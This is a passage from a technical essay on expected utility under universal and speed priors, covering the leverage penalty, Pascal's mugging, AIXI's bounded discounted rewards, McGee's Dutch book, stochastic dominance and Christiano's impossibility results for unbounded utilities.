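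Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives each program a weight of 2^(-2|p|)/t, where t is the number of steps the program takes to print the string. They propose a second speed prior,

S(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|)/t(p, x) over all minimal programs p for x,

which divides each of M's weights by the running time. The 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(-10) under M, 2^(-20) under S and about 2^(-30) under Schmidhuber's prior.

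Under S, a running time of t steps adds log t bits to the log-loss bound. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. The total log loss on those symbols is at most 1,000 + 2 log n bits. After a million symbols, the limit is about 1,040 wrong guesses, compared with 1,000 under M. The limit under S rises by 2 each time the sequence doubles in length.

Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for random sources whose probabilities a program can calculate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. Over n symbols, the expected loss of a predictor that uses S exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most a constant times √(n log n). Their method does not give a useful bound of this kind for Schmidhuber's prior, so they leave that case open. For sequences that a polynomial-time program prints without randomness, predictors that use either prior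 make at most logarithmically many errors.

Dominance fails even for a source that emits only ones. Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so S gives every string of n symbols a probability of at most 1/n. The source gives n ones a probability of 1, so as n grows, S's probability falls below any fixed positive fraction of the source's. S still learns to predict the ones, because its total loss grows only logarithmically. But unless we rescale its predictions, S gives probability zero to an endless run of ones, as Laplace's rule does.

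S can fail to learn at all when the program generating the sequence is slower. If a program needs 2^n steps to print n symbols, the bound is |p| + n bits, which is worse than the n bits lost by always predicting one half. Filan and colleagues show that a program can approximate S to any accuracy in doubly exponential time, and Schmidhuber's prior in exponential time. Putnam's construction therefore produces, for each prior, a computable sequence that it fails to predict. If either prior were computable in polynomial time, that sequence would be too. But both priors learn all sequences computable in polynomial time, so neither prior is itself computable in polynomial time.

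Despite the penalty, the mean of a whole number written in binary is infinite. The number 2^(2^k) is a 1 followed by 2^k zeros, so printing it takes about 2^k steps. The table assumes 16 steps per digit and, as before, 100 bits of instructions. The last three columns give lower bounds on the number's term in the mean, ignoring the constant factor in Schmidhuber's prior.

| k | Number | Steps | Weight 2^(-\|p\|) | Weight 2^(-\|p\|)/t | Weight 2^(-2\|p\|)/t |
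|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2^64 | about 2^10 | 2^(-41) | 2^(-51) | 2^(-156) |
| 7 | 2^128 | about 2^11 | 2^23 | 2^12 | 2^(-93) |
| 8 | 2^256 | about 2^12 | 2^148 | 2^136 | 2^28 |
| 9 | 2^512 | about 2^13 | 2^404 | 2^391 | 2^283 |

At k = 8, dividing by the running time shrinks the term by a factor of only about 4,000, while the number itself is 2^256. Schmidhuber's prior shrinks the terms more because it counts the program's length twice, but this only moves the first term above 1 from k = 7 to k = 8.

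### Quantities that cannot exceed the running time

The mean of f under S is finite, however, if f is never negative and a program needs at least one step for each unit of f, so that f never exceeds the running time t. Each program then adds at most 2^(-|p|)/t × t = 2^(-|p|) to the mean, and by the Kraft inequality these contributions sum to at most 1. If the probabilities of the outcomes sum to less than 1, rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies the mean by a constant, so it stays finite.

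The number of digits in a printed number meets this condition, because printing each digit takes at least one step. Under m, even the logarithm of the number of digits has an infinite mean. Under S, whether the number itself has a finite mean depends on the notation. The mean is finite if programs have to write n as n tally marks instead of in binary.

The same distinction matters for utility. The program in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* computes its huge number in a workspace before it simulates the happy lives. Computing the number may take few steps, but simulating the lives takes at least one step per life. So if utility is proportional to the number of lives and the prior counts every step, the expected utility is finite.

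The average can still diverge if utility grows faster than the running time. If simulating N lives takes about N steps and utility is N², the term for a program p is about N × 2^(-|p|), which has no upper limit. The running-time penalty also fails if an agent values what it perceives, because a program can print a reward of 2^(2^k) in binary without producing anything of that size.

### The leverage penalty

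Another proposal penalises hypotheses by the number of people a decision would affect. The economist Robin Hanson suggested it, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in response to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous benefit for a small payment.

Suppose a hypothesis describes a world of N people in which one person's choice determines what happens to all the others. Someone who might be any of these people has only a 1/N chance of being the one who chooses. Hanson's argument is that a prior should include this factor. If the hypothesis has a description of K bits, the probability of being in that position is then about

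2^(-K) × 1/N.

If the utility is N, the hypothesis adds 2^(-K) × 1/N × N = 2^(-K) to the expected utility. With self-delimiting descriptions, these terms sum to at most 1 over all hypotheses. For example, if the description has 105 bits and N is 2^128, the term is 2^(-105), whereas without the factor 1/N it would be 2^23.

Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty, a weight of 1/N, with the usual penalty for complexity. He needs both because, with the leverage penalty alone, each possible N would add 1 to the expected utility, and the sum would be infinite.

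The penalty is only just large enough. If utility is N², the terms are N × 2^(-K), and the sum diverges because some huge numbers have short descriptions. The sum diverges even if utility is N log log N, because the penalty cancels only the factor N and leaves the mean of log log N, which is infinite under m. So the proposal depends on utility being almost exactly proportional to the number of people, and an agent that values larger populations more than proportionally would need a larger penalty.

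The draft *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* suggests a further condition on the 1/N penalty, which may work only if moral worth depends on being an agent. The penalty assumes that the person choosing could have been any of the N individuals. Suppose instead that one person decides the fate of N animals that could never face such a choice. If we count only possible decision-makers, it is no coincidence that this person is the one deciding, and the penalty disappears.

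This prior loses dominance in a different way. It still gives positive weight to a deterministic hypothesis about N people, so it can learn that hypothesis, but the log-loss bound rises by log₂ N bits. The increase is about 266 bits for N = 10^80, but more than 10^100 bits for N = 10^(10^100), a googolplex, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. For some hypotheses that involve chance, dominance fails completely. If a source chooses N by a St Petersburg game, N has an infinite mean, so a prior under which N has a finite mean cannot dominate that source.

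### Strong evidence for a large effect

For moderately large numbers, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the roughly 10^11 humans who have lived so far could affect about 10^80 centuries of future life. The chance of being in such a position is roughly 10^(-69). An observation offsets this if it is 10^69 times more probable for one of these humans than for anyone else, which is about 230 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary experience easily supplies this much.

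No human experience could provide enough evidence to overcome the penalty when a googolplex of people are at stake. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory evidence could multiply the odds by at most 10^(10^26). He imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the astronomical data. If the equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, someone who applies the penalty has to reject the equations, however well they predict further observations.

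Evidence can still affect decisions under the penalty. Suppose a stranger claims he can save N lives, and we give the claim a probability of 1/N, ignoring its complexity. The expected number of lives saved is 1. An observation that is a billion times more probable if the stranger is telling the truth raises the expected number to about a billion, whatever N is. We might then pay the stranger while remaining almost certain that the claim is false. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this and suggested that someone who saw such evidence should reconsider the prior rather than just apply Bayes' rule.

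Alex Mennen argues that a person who would reconsider never had the prior. Suppose they think the evidence has a probability of 10^(-12) and would give the claim a probability of 1/1,000 after seeing it. To be consistent, they must already give the claim a probability of at least 10^(-12) × 10^(-3) = 10^(-15). If N is more than 10^15, this exceeds the 1/N that the penalty allows. Yudkowsky's defence is that people with limited computing power cannot foresee everything their beliefs imply. Mennen replies that this does not excuse someone who has already worked through the imagined case.

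Mennen's other objection uses a case without the coincidence that the penalty relies on. Suppose a powerful stranger approaches one of N copies of a person and threatens to kill all the others unless that copy pays. Mennen evaluates the choice using updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy with the highest expected utility as judged before any evidence arrives. All the copies follow the same policy, so if the hypothesis is true, a policy of paying saves almost N lives. This benefit doesn't depend on the chance of being the copy approached, so the hypothesis keeps its full weight of 2^(-K).

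Mennen's follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, reports a reply to this: it is much more probable that there are N copies and that ordinary liars approach some of them. A policy of paying then costs many copies money and saves nobody. This may change which policy is better, but the expected utility still isn't finite, because the losses now grow in proportion to N, as the gains do.

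### Excluding hypotheses

We can also give some hypotheses a probability of zero, so that de Blanc's theorems no longer apply. For example, if we assume that at most 10^80 people can ever exist, the expected number of people is at most 10^80.

To get a finite average, we need a single limit on the number of people that applies to all the hypotheses, or a prior over possible limits that makes large ones sufficiently improbable. Assuming only that the universe is finite is not enough, because 2^(2^k) is finite for every k. If we weight the limits by their description lengths, the mean is infinite again. If we instead give a limit of 2^i people a probability of 3/4^i, the weights in Goetz's example, the expected number of people is at most 3, but we then need a reason for choosing these probabilities.

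Updating also can't raise a probability of zero. If the true population is 10^81, no evidence could convince someone whose prior assumed a maximum of 10^80. The leverage penalty would still give a population of 10^81 a positive probability, and about 270 bits of evidence could offset the factor of 1/N.

Limiting computing resources has a similar drawback. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that fixes in advance how much of a program a source may use and how long it may run. If the first limit is logarithmic and the second polynomial, and both are easy to compute, a single polynomial-time predictor works for every source in the class. But for many larger polynomial time limits, there are sources it cannot predict. The second speed prior covers all polynomial-time sources without fixing a time limit in advance, but it is slower to compute.

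If we care about only one nonnegative quantity f, we can exclude far fewer hypotheses. Suppose we have a list of sources with positive weights wᵢ that sum to at most 1, and let Aᵢ be the mean of f under source i. We remove every source for which Aᵢ is infinite and divide each remaining weight by 1 + Aᵢ. The mean of f under the new mixture is the sum of wᵢ × Aᵢ/(1 + Aᵢ) over the remaining sources, which is at most 1. This generalizes the leverage penalty. The new mixture still dominates every remaining source, so it keeps the guarantee of learning them. No prior that gives f a finite mean could dominate the sources we removed.

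However, to calculate these weights we need the mean of f under every source, and the prior depends on what we want to average. For an agent, f is its utility function, so two agents with the same evidence but different utility functions would assign different probabilities to the same events.

A finite expectation may still depend mostly on very improbable outcomes. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* describes near-certainty that enormous effects will not happen as the most promising justification for refusing to pay Pascal's mugger, but notes that an agent with such a prior can still favour some long shots. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^12 lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so an agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved would choose it over saving 900 people for certain.

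## Choosing between actions when expected utilities diverge

If the prior gives every action a finite expected utility, an agent that maximises expected utility can always choose, even when a very unlikely outcome determines the choice. De Blanc's theorem implies that for an agent with Solomonoff's prior and a computably unbounded utility function, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, so maximising expected utility ranks no policy above any other.

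### Ties at infinity

Suppose utility is the number of people saved, with no upper limit, and its expected value is infinite. Saving a thousand people today adds a thousand to that value, which leaves it infinite. An expected-utility maximizer would therefore rate saving them and ignoring them as equally good.

*Surreal Decisions* (2021) describes three coin flips that each give infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first gives 0, the second gives 10,000 and the third gives −10,000. The second is never worse than the other two and is better half the time, yet all three have an expected utility of positive infinity. If tails instead gives negative infinite utility, the expected utility is undefined, even if the coin almost always lands heads.

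These ties undermine the usual argument for maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, explains that many philosophers justify the rule by arguing that these axioms are intuitively rational. Infinite expectations violate two of them:

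- Independence: an agent that prefers Q to P also prefers a coin flip between Q and R to a coin flip between P and R. If R has infinite expected utility, the two coin flips tie.
- The Archimedean axiom: no gamble is infinitely better than another. If an agent prefers 10 dollars to nothing, some chance of playing the St Petersburg game must be small enough that the agent would rather have the 10 dollars. But every positive chance of playing has an infinite mean.

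### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of simulated people. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger without a weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

Suppose the stranger promises to save 2^128 lives, and the agent gives this a probability of 2^(-105). Paying then saves an expected 2^23 lives, or about 8.4 million. The agent has to pay unless refusing has a comparable chance of saving as many.

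This is a different problem from divergence. If no outcome can involve more than 2^128 lives, every expected utility is finite and the rule gives a definite answer, but the objection is that this answer seems absurd. Conversely, the St Petersburg game has an infinite mean although no single outcome dominates it, since each possible payoff adds 1 dollar to the mean.

An agent with Solomonoff's prior and unbounded utility has both problems. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* calls the agent's condition "chronic Pascal's mugging", because the huge terms are in its expected-utility sums whether or not a stranger promises anything. A stranger's promise adds 2^23 to the sum for paying, but by the earlier calculation, a hypothesis on which refusing saves 2^256 lives can add 2^148 to the sum for refusing.

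### How AIXI keeps its sums finite

AIXI avoids divergence through its definition of utility. Wyeth and Hutter give its value as the expectation of

γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …,

where each reward rₜ comes from a finite set and the discount weights γₜ have a finite sum. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γₜ = 2^(-t), the total is between 0 and 1 for every possible history, and so is its expectation under every policy. The weights after step 20 add up to about one millionth, so no hypothesis about later events can change the value by more than that.

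Bounded rewards and discounting are both necessary. The total in de Blanc's example of ten discounted rewards is unbounded because a single reward can be arbitrarily large. If rewards are 0 or 1 but there is no discounting, an environment can give a reward of 1 at every step up to step 2^(2^k), for any k, and 0 from then on, so the total reward is also unbounded.

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions that need not be sums of rewards, but they require these functions to be continuous. This means that as n grows, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share the first n steps of an infinite history must both converge to the utility of that infinite history. Events far enough in the future therefore make almost no difference to the utility.

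Because an agent of this kind has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, continuity implies that utility is bounded. Suppose utility had no upper limit. Then at least one of the finitely many first steps would have continuations with arbitrarily high utility, as would some second step after it, and so on. These steps form an infinite history, and for every n, some histories that share its first n steps have arbitrarily high utility. But continuity requires the utilities of those histories to approach the infinite history's own finite utility as n grows, so they can't be arbitrarily high for every n.

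For example, let utility be the number of 1s before the first 0. After any number of 1s, the final count can still be as large as we like, so the function is discontinuous at the endless sequence of 1s, whatever finite utility we assign to that sequence.

Continuity also guarantees that a best policy exists, which boundedness alone does not. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first step at which it chooses action 1. Waiting until step 100 gives 0.99, and waiting one more step always gives slightly more, but waiting forever gives 0. Every policy has a finite value, so the agent can compare any two, but none is best. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, because that history has a utility of 0, but after any finite wait the agent can still get a reward close to 1.

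### Arguments for bounded utility

If every utility lies between −B and B, then every expected utility does too, whatever the prior and the evidence. Bounding the utility function therefore guarantees convergence without excluding any hypothesis.

Leonard Savage's axioms of 1954 lead to the same restriction. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent has preferences between all such acts. Two of his principles conflict with unbounded utility:

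- if two acts differ only in some states that have positive probability, and one gives a better outcome in those states, it is the better act;
- if an act is at least as good as every possible outcome of a second act, it is at least as good as the second act.

Suppose an agent's utility is proportional to money. Let S be the St Petersburg game, and let S⁺ be the same game with a lowest prize of 3 dollars instead of 2. By the first principle, S⁺ is better than S. But S is better than any fixed sum of money, so it is better than every prize in S⁺. By the second principle, S is then at least as good as S⁺, which contradicts the first result. If utility is bounded, S is no longer better than every possible prize, so this contradiction does not arise.

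*Utility need not be bounded*, an online discussion, describes a revision of Savage's axioms that allows unbounded utility and the better-behaved infinite games. This might suit a gambler who can decline the other games. But under Solomonoff's prior, if utility is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every available action diverges, so a theory that excludes badly behaved games would exclude every action.

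*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises a more concrete argument by the economist Robert Aumann. If utility is unbounded, then for any positive probability, however small, there is a prize so good that a rational person would trade a long and happy life for a gamble that wins the prize with that probability and otherwise kills them at once. Aumann found this implausible. The paper argues that his argument fails for someone who assigns infinite utility to a long and happy life and ranks nothing above it.

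Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe Methuselah, who sees no problem with such gambles. He prefers any positive chance of extending his life to a guaranteed dollar, if the extension is long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but only an unbounded utility function can represent them. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, also distrust intuitions about enormous prizes. They cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

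### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Vann McGee constructed one against agents with unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). Arntzenius and colleagues restate it with a fair coin tossed until it lands tails. The table shows what the agent wins or loses in dollars, assuming that utility equals the dollar amount. An empty cell means the bet is void.

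| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −46 | 0.03125 |

Bet 5 also pays 93 dollars if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the pattern continues without end. Bet 1 loses 1 dollar if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero.

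Every bet has a positive expected value, and these values add up to 2 dollars. But an agent that accepts all the bets loses exactly 1 dollar, no matter which toss is the first to land tails. For example, if it is toss 3, the agent wins 21 dollars on bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4.

Accepting any finite number of the bets is favourable. With the first ten, the agent usually loses 1 dollar but has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 3,069, so the expected value is about 2 dollars. Each additional bet makes the large win larger but less probable, and an agent that accepts all of the infinitely many bets has no chance of winning. *Trust in Bayes*, another online discussion, explains that this happens because the expectation of an infinite sum can differ from the sum of the expectations. The two are equal if the running total of utility stays within fixed limits.

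Arntzenius and colleagues deny that the agent is irrational. They argue that infinitely many favourable deals can form an unfavourable package even when no chance is involved. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Eve does better to take each piece than to leave it, whatever else she takes, but taking them all gets her expelled. If Eve has to choose all at once, she should compare whole sets of pieces. McGee's agent can likewise compare whole sets of bets and reject the complete set.

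They also split each bet among many people, each of whom risks losing 1 dollar for a chance to win more than 2. Every person then has a favourable bet even if their utility is bounded, but the group as a whole still loses a dollar. Bounding each person's utility therefore doesn't remove the puzzle for groups.

McGee's argument shows that individually good choices can add up to a bad one. An agent with Solomonoff's prior and an unbounded computable utility function has trouble judging even a single choice. The expected values in the table assume that the agent can set aside everything else it cares about. If its total expected utility is infinite with or without bet 1, it has no reason to count bet 1 as favourable.

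### What a bound costs

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas object that an agent with bounded utility has to become almost indifferent to further gains once the stakes are high. Suppose saving n lives has utility n/(n + 10^9), which is always below 1. Saving 10^12 people for certain then has a utility of about 0.999001, while a 99.9% chance of saving more people has an expected utility below 0.999, however many more there are. The agent therefore refuses to take a 0.1% risk of saving no one, even to save a googolplex times as many people.

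The agent's decision also depends on people it can't affect. Suppose utility depends on the total number of happy lives in the universe, and 10^15 of them already exist in distant galaxies. Adding 10^12 lives for certain is then worse than a 99.9% chance of adding 10^15, although the options on Earth are the same as they would be without those distant lives.

But an agent with unbounded utility can accept a series of small risks that add up to near-certain death. Suppose an agent is certain of one more year of life and can make a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. If utility is proportional to years, every trade raises expected utility. After 50,000 trades, the agent has less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years, and otherwise dies at once. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*,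 notes that his argument is very similar to the one Beckstead and Thomas make against such recklessness. A commenter there traces that argument to an earlier post by Yudkowsky, *The Lifespan Dilemma*.

An agent that applies the bounded function above to years of life makes twelve trades and stops, with a 98.8% chance of living a trillion years. Someone who finds it absurd to turn down a small risk at that point can raise the constant above 10^9, but this makes the agent easier to mug. With a constant of 10^40, the stranger's promise to save 2^128 lives, at a probability of 2^(-105), is worth as much as saving about 8 million people for certain. With the original constant, it is worth far less than saving one person. The bound therefore has to be low enough for the agent to resist muggers and high enough for it to still care about large gains, and no argument for boundedness determines where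 to set it.

Another objection is that decision theory shouldn't determine what an agent cares about. As a comment quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post puts it, "The utility function is not up for grabs." We can convert an unbounded utility function into a bounded one that ranks all certain outcomes in the same order. This changes only the ranking of gambles, but gambles are what matter for Methuselah. Christiano thinks giving up unbounded utility is by far the easiest solution, but concedes that it may not be an option for someone who really has such preferences.

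### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One way to keep unbounded utility is to treat any outcome whose probability is below some threshold as impossible. If the threshold is one in a million, at most a million outcomes remain, so the expected utility is finite.

The result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, every record has a probability of less than one in a million, so the rule would exclude them all. If we combine the records by their number of heads, the rule keeps most of the probability. Ignoring small risks one at a time is also dangerous. An agent that ignores a 1 in 2 million chance of death each time it crosses a road has about a 63% chance of dying over 2 million crossings.

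Christiano objects that mixing gambles can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose a ticket costs 1 dollar and has a 1.5 in a million chance of winning a huge prize, and the agent prefers buying it to doing nothing. Now suppose the agent is offered a deal in which it buys the ticket only if a coin lands heads. The chance of the prize is now 0.75 in a million, which is small enough for the agent to ignore, so it considers only the cost and refuses the deal. Yet after heads it would want the ticket, and after tails it would have lost nothing. Christiano considers this much less appealing than giving up unbounded utility.

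A trimmed mean avoids the problem of how to divide the outcomes, but it too ignores rare disasters.

### Stochastic dominance

Another rule compares the actions' whole distributions of utility instead of their means. Action A stochastically dominates action B if, for every level of utility, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for some level A is more likely. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes that a rational agent may choose any action that no other action stochastically dominates.

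He gives an example with two options that each have a 45% chance of infinite utility and a 45% chance of infinite disutility. In the remaining 10% of cases, the first option gives a utility of 10 and the second gives 11. Both expected utilities are undefined, but the second option dominates the first, so the agent has to choose it. The rule also ranks the three coin flips from *Surreal Decisions* correctly.

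However, stochastic dominance does not settle many ordinary choices. Neither a certain gain of 1 nor an even chance of 3 dominates the other, since the certain gain is more likely to give at least 1 and the even chance is more likely to give at least 3. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about other things of value can help settle such choices. If the agent's total utility also includes an independent quantity that varies over hundreds of units, with slowly falling tails, the even chance of 3 can dominate the certain gain, because it gives a higher probability of reaching or exceeding every possible total.

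Under Solomonoff's prior, the rest of the world isn't independent of the action, because the action triggers enormous rewards in some environments. Dominance also requires one action to do at least as well at every level of utility, including levels such as 2^(2^k), where short programs make the probability jump. We can approximate the probability of reaching a level only from below, so in general no program can confirm that one action's probability is at least as high as another's. If neither action dominates, Tarsney's rule permits both, even when the choice is between paying the mugger and refusing.

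### Comparing actions by expected difference

If two actions have infinite expected utilities, the expected difference between them may still be finite. We can subtract one action's utility from the other's under each hypothesis and average the results. *Evaluating the Infinite* cites work by Mark Colyvan and others on ordering prospects without assigning them numerical values. Colyvan's 2008 proposal uses expected differences. Adding a 1 dollar bonus to the St Petersburg game improves every outcome by 1 dollar, so the expected difference between the games with and without the bonus is 1 dollar.

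This rule also gets past de Blanc's original construction, because the environments in his proof ignore the agent's actions and therefore cancel out.

But we can construct other environments that respond to the action. Suppose the agent has to choose between actions a and b, and its utility depends on its perceptions and is computably unbounded from above. For each k, a program can do the following:

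- reproduce everything the agent has seen so far;
- if the agent chooses a, print perceptions that guarantee a utility of at least 2^(2^k);
- if the agent chooses b, print a fixed continuation with utility u₀.

The program needs c bits of instructions plus ℓ(k) bits for k, so the environment adds at least

2^(-c-ℓ(k)) × (2^(2^k) − u₀)

to the expected difference in favour of a, provided that 2^(2^k) is larger than u₀. If the instructions take 100 bits and u₀ is 0, this is 2^23 at k = 7 and 2^148 at k = 8. Exchanging a and b in the program gives another family of environments, which contribute equally enormous amounts in favour of b, apart from a constant factor. The positive and negative parts of the expected difference are therefore both infinite, and it is undefined.

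This happens even if utility has a lower bound. Each action then has an expected utility of positive infinity, but the difference between two actions' utilities is unbounded in both directions.

Cancelling each environment that rewards a against the matching one that rewards b works only if the two programs have exactly the same weight. If the program that rewards b is one bit longer, it cancels only half of the other's contribution, leaving 2^22 in favour of a at k = 7 and 2^147 at k = 8. On another universal machine, the programs that reward b might be the shorter ones. Matching the environments in pairs also imposes an order on the sum, and other orders give different answers.

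Arntzenius and colleagues describe two lottery tickets that show how an undefined difference can mislead an agent. For each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the probability that ticket A is worth 2^n dollars and ticket B is worth 2^(n+1) is 1/8 × (3/4)^n, and the probability that these values are swapped is the same. If we learn that A is worth 8 dollars, B is worth 16 with probability 3/7 and 4 with probability 4/7. B's mean value is then about 9.14 dollars, so we should want to switch to B.

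The same is true for every possible value of A, so an agent with ticket A may decide to pay a cent to swap it for B without looking at A's value. But the tickets are symmetrical, so by the same reasoning the agent then pays a cent to switch back. It ends up with its original ticket and 2 cents less.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs argue that this kind of loss doesn't come from a badly chosen method of calculation. They consider an agent called Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and is risk-neutral about gambles with finitely many outcomes. She prefers one option to another if it is certain to be at least as good and might be better. They also assume she can compare any two options.

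For Lin, the St Petersburg game is worth more than any finite sum. But the game always pays a finite sum, so anything worth more than every finite sum is certain to be better than whatever the game pays. Russell and Isaacs conclude that no possible outcome, real or imaginary, has exactly the same value as the game, even if the scale of utilities includes infinite numbers. *Evaluating the Infinite* assigns different infinite numbers to gambles with infinite means, which can help an agent rank them, but it can't make any certain outcome equal in value to the game.

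Suppose Lin owns a ticket A for one St Petersburg game. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket B for another, independent game, and to add 100 dollars. Lin pays 50 dollars to travel to the meeting. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid 16 dollars. She refuses the exchange, as she would have whatever B had paid, because A is worth more to her than any finite amount. She goes home 50 dollars poorer than if she had never left.

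Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list of events, each with positive probability, and option B is at least as good as option A given each event, then B must be at least as good overall. If B is also better given at least one of the events, it must be better overall.

Given any particular result of game A, Lin prefers ticket B, so by the principle she must prefer B overall. But given any particular result of game B, she prefers ticket A, so she must also prefer A overall. She can't strictly prefer each ticket to the other, so her preferences conflict with the principle however she calculates expected values.

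An agent could reject the principle for infinite lists and keep it for finite ones. Russell and Isaacs reply that the main arguments for the finite version apply equally to infinite lists. An agent that violates either version may choose a strategy certain to turn out worse than another, pay to avoid information, or refuse the advice of a better-informed friend who shares its goals. For example, Lin would do better to commit to the exchange before learning what B pays.

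Arntzenius and colleagues reply to cases of this kind by arguing that someone who can't control her later choices may be unlucky without being irrational. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would excuse violations of the finite principle too. Their answer won't persuade anyone who rejects the finite principle, but it makes it hard to accept only one version of the principle.

The principle rules out any infinite series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Bounded utility satisfies the principle, but so do some preferences with infinite utilities. Russell and Isaacs describe someone for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, which is better than staying at home. She chooses the option with the higher probability of the aquarium and uses the probability of the park only to break ties. These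 preferences violate the Archimedean axiom, but they don't lead to Lin's losses.

In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) represents such preferences by sequences of bounded numbers, which we compare like words in a dictionary. Because each number is bounded, its mean converges under any prior, including Solomonoff's. An agent can therefore have infinite utilities without divergence, but not finite utilities that grow without limit.

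### Christiano's impossibility results

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that it can compare every pair of options. He shows that three conditions are inconsistent:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, where each outcome after X₁ is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from X₀. More exactly, the agent prefers an even chance of X₀ or X₁ to X₀, an even chance of X₀ or X₂ to X₁, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ to X₂, and so on.
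- Dominance: if the agent replaces every component of a mixture, finite or infinite, with something it prefers, it prefers the new mixture.

To prove this, take a lottery that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Replace each Xₙ with an even chance of X₀ or Xₙ₊₁. Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new lottery is better. But the probabilities haven't changed. X₀ still has probability 1/2, and each Xₙ₊₁ has half the original probability of Xₙ, which is the probability it started with. The agent therefore prefers the lottery to itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

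If outcomes can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, a weaker principle is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some fixed outcome is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Consider a lottery with payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. We can group the payoffs in two ways:

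- Combine 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on. The first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 to the mean, and every later pair also contributes a negative amount. Each pair is worse than nothing, so the whole lottery is too.
- Leave 1 by itself, then combine −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on. The payoff of 1 contributes 1/2, the first pair contributes −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, and every later pair also contributes a positive amount. The whole lottery is now better than nothing.

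The lottery can't be both. Replacing the numbers with an extended system that includes infinities doesn't remove the contradiction, because Christiano's general version requires only that each outcome is more than twice as important as the one before, and in the opposite direction.

One commenter replied that the proofs assume preferences over every infinite mixture of lotteries. An agent could allow only lotteries in which extremely good and bad outcomes are sufficiently improbable, and any finite mixture of these would still be allowed. This restriction is consistent, and a prior with something like the leverage penalty might achieve it. But under Solomonoff's prior, the expectation of any unbounded computable utility function still diverges. According to a later reply, expectations also seem to diverge under the distribution a person actually has over possible worlds, at least for the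 number of happy people.

Someone could also consider only finitely many outcomes at a time, but Christiano doubts that unbounded utility would then still mean anything. Even if each decision has finitely many outcomes, a person might face any of infinitely many decisions, so parents deciding how to raise a child would still face infinitely many outcomes.

Christiano recommends that people committed to unbounded utility give up the idea that preferences rank probability distributions. They would instead compare uncertain situations directly, using some richer description of uncertainty, which he doesn't specify.
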